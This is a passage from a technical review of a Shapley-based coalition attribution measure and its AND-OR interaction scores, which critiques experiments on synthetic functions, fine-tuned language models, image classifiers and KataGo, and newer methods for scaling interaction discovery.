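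This result proves the uniqueness of the AND-only form of A(S). The multiple is |S|, which gives the relation φ(i) = A(S)/|S| in Corollary 3.5. Zheng and colleagues derived that relation from their formula, whereas Fujimoto and colleagues used a version of it to derive the formula. The choice between the axioms matters because they can require different values for the same partnership. In x1·x2·x3, inputs 1 and 2 form a partnership. Their Shapley values sum to 2/3, but the merged pair's value is 1/2, so the index cannot equal both.

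### Alternatives that avoid the gap or limit the interactions

The Banzhaf value avoids the regrouping gap for pairs, because a merged pair's value always equals the sum of the two players' separate values, a property called 2-efficiency. In x1·x2·x3, inputs 1 and 2 have 1/4 each, and the merged pair has 1/2. In the four-input example, 4.5 and 6.75 add up to the merged pair's 11.25. The 2023 version of the coalition paper is therefore too broad in stating that neither the Shapley nor the Banzhaf value can eliminate the conflict.

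The property does not extend to larger groups. If a model has one interaction among three inputs, their Banzhaf values add up to 3/4 of the interaction's effect, while the merged trio receives all of it. Merging a pair can also change the value of an input outside the pair. In the product example, merging inputs 1 and 2 raises the value of input 3 from 1/4 to 1/2.

Faith-Shap, introduced by Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar, instead approximates the model's masked outputs using effects of sets up to a chosen size. It fits these effects by weighted least squares and requires them to add up to the full output. If the largest allowed set is a pair, the effect of {1,2} in the four-input example is 9.6, with 6 from the pair's own interaction and 3.6 from the four-input interaction, which the approximation has to represent through smaller sets. The 9.6 is a coefficient in the approximation,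 not the pair's total importance.

### Should members share an interaction equally?

Both A(S) and C(S) inherit equal sharing from the Shapley value. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that this value can underrate important inputs when their roles overlap. One of their examples is

max(x1, x2, x3, 4·x4) + max(6·x5, 6·x6, 6·x7, 7·x8)

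Input 8 alone raises the output by 7, and input 4 alone raises it by 4. But input 8 has a lower Shapley value than input 4, 2.5 compared with 3.25. Inputs 5, 6 and 7 can replace most of what input 8 does, so input 8 often contributes little when it is added after one of them.

Chang and colleagues blame negative interactions, where one input reduces what another contributes, combined with the requirement that attributions add up to the output. AND-OR interactions give a slightly different diagnosis. One can write the second maximum as an OR interaction of 6 among inputs 5 to 8, plus a separate effect of 1 for input 8. Neither effect is negative, but input 8 still receives 6/4 + 1 = 2.5. Its score is lower because the effect of 6, which any of the four inputs could have produced alone, is divided equally among them. Adding OR interactions to the description shows this redundancy but does not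 answer the objection.

Their alternative keeps only the positive interactions, which gives inputs 8 and 4 the values 7 and 4. The attributions no longer add up to the output. In this example, the eight scores total 32, while the full output is 11. They caution that dropping negative interactions can misrepresent a model when decreases in its output are meaningful, as in regression. Which score is better depends on whether the goal is to measure what an input could do by itself or to account for the output the model gave.

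Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, object more broadly to sharing dividends equally, which they find unclear as a way to interpret a model. Equal weights are only one option, since any nonnegative weights that add up to 1 within each interaction distribute the whole output. In their view, efficiency is the property that matters, and the choice of the function v matters more than the sharing rule. On this view, the coalition paper's attributions depend heavily on how the analyst masks inputs, because no sharing rule can repair a poor choice of v.

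Regrouped Shapley values do better than A(S) on efficiency. If the analyst merges both {1,2} and {3,4} in the four-input example, the two players receive 16.5 and 10.5, which add up to the output gap of 27. The coalition attributions leave 3 of that gap unassigned. An analyst who needs to divide a prediction completely among phrases has a good reason to merge the words in each phrase and recompute.

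There is still a case for equal sharing. Masking any member of an AND interaction removes the same effect, so the interaction gives no reason to favour one member. Il Idrissi and colleagues also note that the Shapley value corresponds to a uniform distribution over orders of arrival. This distribution has maximum entropy, so it assumes the least about which input comes first. Knowing that some inputs cause others can justify a different distribution. Chang and colleagues themselves defend the Shapley value for convex games, in which an input's contribution never shrinks as others join. In these games, the Shapley value gives the members of every group, in total, at least what the group could produce alone.

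Theorem 3.4 does not help to choose between these rules, because the decomposition exists however each interaction is shared among its members. Equal sharing only determines the numbers in it. For any choice of shares, a coalition's attribution can be defined as the sum of its members' shares of the interactions that contain the whole coalition. The difference between this attribution and the sum of the members' individual attributions then consists of partial interactions, which contain only some of the coalition's members.

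## Experiments on artificial functions, trained networks and the game of Go

Theorem 3.6 divides each member's Shapley value into an equal share of A(S) and a remainder that comes from partial interactions. If the remainder is small, the model mostly uses that member together with the rest of the coalition. Zheng and colleagues use this idea to define three scores that range from 0 to 1, which they apply to artificial functions, text and images. For Go, they report the coalition attributions themselves.

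### Three scores for a coalition

Write a = A(S)/|S| for the equal share and p(i) = φ(i) − a for the remainder. The score R compares their sizes:

R(i) = |a| / ( |a| + |p(i)| )

The scores R' and Q use the strength of each interaction regardless of its sign, w(T) = |I_and(T)| + |I_or(T)|:

R'(i) = [ Σ over T ⊇ S of w(T)/|T| ] / [ Σ over T ∋ i of w(T)/|T| ]

Q(S) = [ Σ over T ⊇ S of |S|·w(T)/|T| ] / [ Σ over T with T ∩ S ≠ ∅ of |T ∩ S|·w(T)/|T| ]

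R and R' describe one member of the coalition, while Q describes the whole coalition.

The four-input example has interactions of 12 on {1,2,3,4}, 6 on {1,2} and 9 on {2,3,4}. The coalition {1,2} has an attribution of 12, so a = 6. Input 1 has no remainder, so R(1) = 1. Input 2 has a remainder of 3, so R(2) = 6/9, or about 0.67. R' gives the same two values because every effect is positive. Q is 12/15, or 0.8.

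R can be misleading when effects have opposite signs. If input 2 also has an effect of −3 on its own, this cancels input 2's share of the interaction on {2,3,4}. R(2) then rises to 1, although the model now uses input 2 outside the coalition in two ways instead of one. R'(2) falls to 0.5 and Q falls to 0.67, so they are more reliable here.

An analyst cannot use any of the scores to decide how to group the inputs. A single input has no partial interactions, so its Q is always 1 if the model uses it, and an analyst could maximise Q without grouping anything.

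A coalition's Q also depends on its size. If all 1,023 nonempty sets of ten inputs had equally strong interactions, so that no group stood out, every pair would have a Q of 0.45, every trio 0.20 and every group of four 0.09. But in a model whose only interaction includes all ten inputs, every coalition has a Q of 1, even a random one. A score therefore means little without the scores of other coalitions of the same size in the same input.

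The scores also depend on the AND-OR split. For x1 + x2, one of the splits with the lowest loss gives the pair a Q of 0 and another gives it a Q of 1.

### Functions with known interactions

Zheng and colleagues first check their theorems numerically. They compute Shapley values directly for trained networks and compare them with the values given by Theorem 3.6. They do the same for the full output with Corollary 3.8. The average errors are around 10⁻⁷, about the size of rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. They conclude that the small errors prove the theory correct, but the algebra had already proved it. The check shows that the code works, but it doesn't show whether the measure is useful.

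The next experiment uses networks whose correct interactions are known. Zheng and colleagues wrote 20 functions of the form

f(x) = Σ over k of w_k · Π over j ∈ T_k of x_j

where each input is 0 or 1 and each set T_k is a true interaction with weight w_k. They trained a small network to reproduce each function and scored three types of coalition.

| Type of coalition | Relation to the true interactions | Mean R | Mean R' | Mean Q |
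|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely faithful | Some contain all of it, none contain only part | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Partially faithful | Some contain all of it, others only part | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Purely unfaithful | Some contain part of it, none contain all | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

Zheng and colleagues define the purely faithful type more strictly in their conference slides, where one true interaction must contain the coalition and no other interaction may overlap with it.

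Q clearly separates faithful from unfaithful coalitions, but most of this separation follows from the experiment's design. On the functions themselves, Q is exactly 1 for a purely faithful coalition and exactly 0 for a purely unfaithful one, because the categories use the same distinction as the score. A network that reproduces a function on every combination of inputs must have the same AND interactions, since the method computes interactions from outputs alone. The experiment therefore tests whether the networks learned the functions and whether the fitted split recovered the right interactions. Both worked well, with errors of about 0.05 where Q should be 1 and smaller errors where it should be 0.

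These conditions are easy for the method because the functions contain only AND interactions and 0 is an obvious value for a masked input. The partially faithful coalitions could have provided a harder test, since each has a true Q that can be calculated from the function, but the paper reports the networks' average of 0.590 without the true average.

### Phrases in film reviews and regions of images

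For real tasks, nobody knows the true interactions, so Zheng and colleagues used human judgement as the standard. They fine-tuned the language models BERT-large and LLaMA on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. In each sentence, they picked ten words by hand as the input variables. They marked phrases that people would read as units and chose random groups of words for comparison.

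| Coalition and model | Q | R of each word | R' of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mesmerizing performances", BERT-large | 0.743 | 0.690, 0.677 | 0.682, 0.685 |
| "mesmerizing performances", LLaMA | 0.746 | 0.611, 0.726 | 0.652, 0.739 |
| "rivaling blair", BERT-large | 0.425 | 0.145, 0.250 | 0.391, 0.466 |

The second phrase splits the film title "Blair Witch", so it should score low. Its Q of 0.425 is close to the 0.45 that any pair would have if all interactions were equally strong, while "mesmerizing performances" scores well above that.

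However, the published Q scores for "mesmerizing performances" cannot be right. The numerator of R' is the same for every member of a coalition, so Q is the harmonic mean of the members' R' scores and must lie between the lowest and highest of them. The Q scores for "rivaling blair" are within this range, but both scores for "mesmerizing performances" are above it. Calculating Q from the printed R' scores gives 0.683 for BERT-large and 0.693 for LLaMA, which are still higher than the scores for "rivaling blair".

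The comparison is also confounded, because the two phrases come from different sentences and only one contains a word of strong praise. Scoring "blair witch" against "rivaling blair" in the same sentence would isolate the effect of cutting a phrase in the wrong place. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that a coalition which mixes relevant and irrelevant words is usually a sign of a flaw in the model's representation. But a low score for "rivaling blair" suggests that the model represents the title correctly, since it should not treat those two words as a unit.

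The image experiments follow the same plan. Zheng and colleagues trained two classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10). They divided each image into 8 × 8 regions and picked ten by hand. Three regions that together show a horse's head received high scores on VGG-11, and randomly chosen regions received low ones. But the regions that make up a recognisable part are usually adjacent, while random regions are often scattered. These networks combine nearby pixels first, so neighbouring regions might interact strongly whatever they show. Adjacent regions with no recognisable content would have been a better control.

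The paper shows selected examples for both text and images, but gives no averages over a test set and no threshold above which a coalition counts as faithful. The examples show that the scores can agree with human judgement, but not how often they do.

### Shapes in Go

Even expert judgement is an uncertain standard in Go, because the best programs play better than people. KataGo, a free program that has beaten top human players, combines a search through possible moves with a value network that estimates each side's chance of winning from the current board. Zheng and colleagues study the value network alone, using a method that Zhou and colleagues developed in October 2023.

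KataGo first plays 40 moves against itself. Professional players then choose five white and five black stones as the input variables, and the other stones stay on the board as a fixed background. Masking a stone means removing it. The output v is based on the log odds that white wins, so a positive attribution means the stones help white.

Removing stones creates boards unlike those in real games. Players take turns, so real positions have similar numbers of white and black stones, but a masked board can keep all five chosen white stones and none of the black ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the average score levels off as this imbalance grows, which produces interactions among many stones. These interactions are hard to interpret and rarely recur in other games.

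To reduce the problem, they subtract a correction from the score, with a separate number for each of the eleven possible imbalances. Zheng and colleagues print the correction with a plus sign. They fit these numbers and the AND-OR split jointly to make the interactions as sparse as possible. This made interactions among large groups much weaker, and more than 90 percent of all interactions in 50 positions had small effects.

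This correction changes v, so the Shapley values depend on the fit too. It shifts every white stone's Shapley value by the same amount and every black stone's by the opposite amount. The attributions therefore describe an adjusted score, which differs from KataGo's own estimate on most masked boards.

Zhou and colleagues marked 50 coalitions with guidance from professional players and compared the coalitions' attributions with the players' understanding. In one game, the coalition of stones 1, 5 and 8 had a higher attribution than the coalition of stones 1, 2 and 8. The players agreed that stone 5 was worth more, because it protected four other white stones while stone 2 did little. This comparison is reasonable, since the coalitions have the same size and differ by one stone.

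Other apparent matches rest on a weaker inference. In another game, adding white stone 1 to the coalition {2,3,8} lowered the coalition's attribution, and the study takes this as a sign that stone 1 was a low-value move. But adding a useful input can also lower a coalition's attribution, as adding input 3 to {1,2} does in the four-input example. The drop in the Go example could mean that stones 2, 3 and 8 have strong joint effects without stone 1. Stone 1's Shapley value would be better evidence of whether the move had low value.

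Some attributions made no sense to the players. The group of stones 6, 7 and 8 had an attribution of 1.00, in white's favour, while the group of stones 3, 6 and 7 had one of −1.15, in black's favour. In another game, stones 1, 2, 3 and 4 had a group attribution of 1.34, and stones 1, 2, 3 and 9 had one of −1.71.

For the 2025 paper, Zheng and colleagues hired five expert players to judge the fit on more boards. Some candidate shapes were classical patterns, and others came from the network's strongest interactions. On the experts' advice, they left out coalitions of more than six stones, which they considered likely to be noise. Some of the remaining shapes again did not match human intuition. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people judge a shape by looking a few moves ahead, while the value network has learned long-term regularities from far more games than a person could study. They add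 that the experts reported learning something new from the patterns.

That explanation is plausible, since KataGo must have learned things about Go that people have not. But the measure could also produce strange shapes. The method feeds the network unnatural boards, fits a correction to the outputs, and then chooses a split that may not be unique. Each step can change the sign of a coalition's attribution even though the network stays the same.

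The experiments can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because agreement with the players was taken as support for the measure and disagreement as a possible discovery. No result would have counted against the measure. The players' judgements were also not fully independent, at least in 2023, when they co-wrote the study.

A better test would check whether a shape's attribution keeps its sign on other boards where the shape has the same role, as it should if the shape reflects real knowledge. In a similar illustration by Zhou and colleagues, three interactions, each among three stones, carry over from one board to another, but an interaction among eight stones does not. Another test would check whether players who study the unfamiliar shapes make better moves afterwards.

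### The cost of exact interactions

All these experiments on real tasks use ten input variables because the exact method needs the model's output on every masked version of the input. Ten variables require 1,024 outputs, 20 require about a million, and 30 require more than a billion. The problem of fitting the AND-OR split grows at the same rate.

Choosing ten variables by hand also affects the attributions. If three stones share an interaction and the analyst leaves one of them in the background, the other two appear to produce the whole effect, so their coalition receives all of it instead of two thirds.

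Newer methods can find interactions in much longer inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles inputs of around 1,000 words by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words. It describes the output as a sum of terms whose signs depend on whether an odd or even number of their words are masked. To find the important terms, it chooses the masks with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. Each strong term leaves a distinctive pattern of signs in the outputs, and decoding the pattern identifies the words involved.

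With the main setting, SPEX needs 31,488 outputs for an input of 93 to 215 variables and 43,008 for one of 974 to 1,992. It has no advantage for ten variables, because the same setting needs 16,128 outputs and only 1,024 exist.

In exchange, SPEX only approximates the model's output. Kang and colleagues masked inputs at random and measured how much of the variation in the output the approximation explained. It explained nearly all of the variation for film reviews of 8 to 15 words. For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, it explained 71 percent, while the best method that scores each word separately explained 59 percent. On DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning about a paragraph, SPEX explained between 48 and 67 percent.

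In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of model runs by about a factor of ten. They train a set of decision trees to imitate the model's outputs on masked inputs and then extract the interactions from the trees. This works because when a large group of inputs has a strong interaction, subsets of that group usually do too.

If partial interactions were common in real models, high Q scores would be rare, but the finding doesn't show how common such interactions are, because the terms in this method are not AND interactions. For example, the product x1·x2·x3 has a single AND interaction, but its odd-even description has terms of equal size on every subset of the three inputs.

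An analyst could combine these methods with A(S), since Kang and colleagues give a formula that converts their terms into AND interactions. The conversion doubles a term once for each input in its set, so an error in a five-input term becomes 32 times as large. It also provides only the AND version of the measure, which is the chaining index of 1999. Including OR interactions would require a new way to fit the split, because the present method would need 2¹⁰⁰ adjustable numbers for 100 inputs.

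### Later uses

The two Go studies appear to be the only published applications of A(S) to a practical question. The AND and OR interactions underlying A(S) have attracted more interest. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) uses them to study what supervised fine-tuning changes in language models.

Qin and colleagues scored 50 language models by the average relative change in their strong interactions when the prompt changed slightly. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones, and fine-tuned models were less sensitive than base models. Worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. These improvements came mainly from interactions among few words, while interactions among many words remained the least stable. This matters for attributing long phrases, because A(S) uses only interactions with at least as many members as the coalition.
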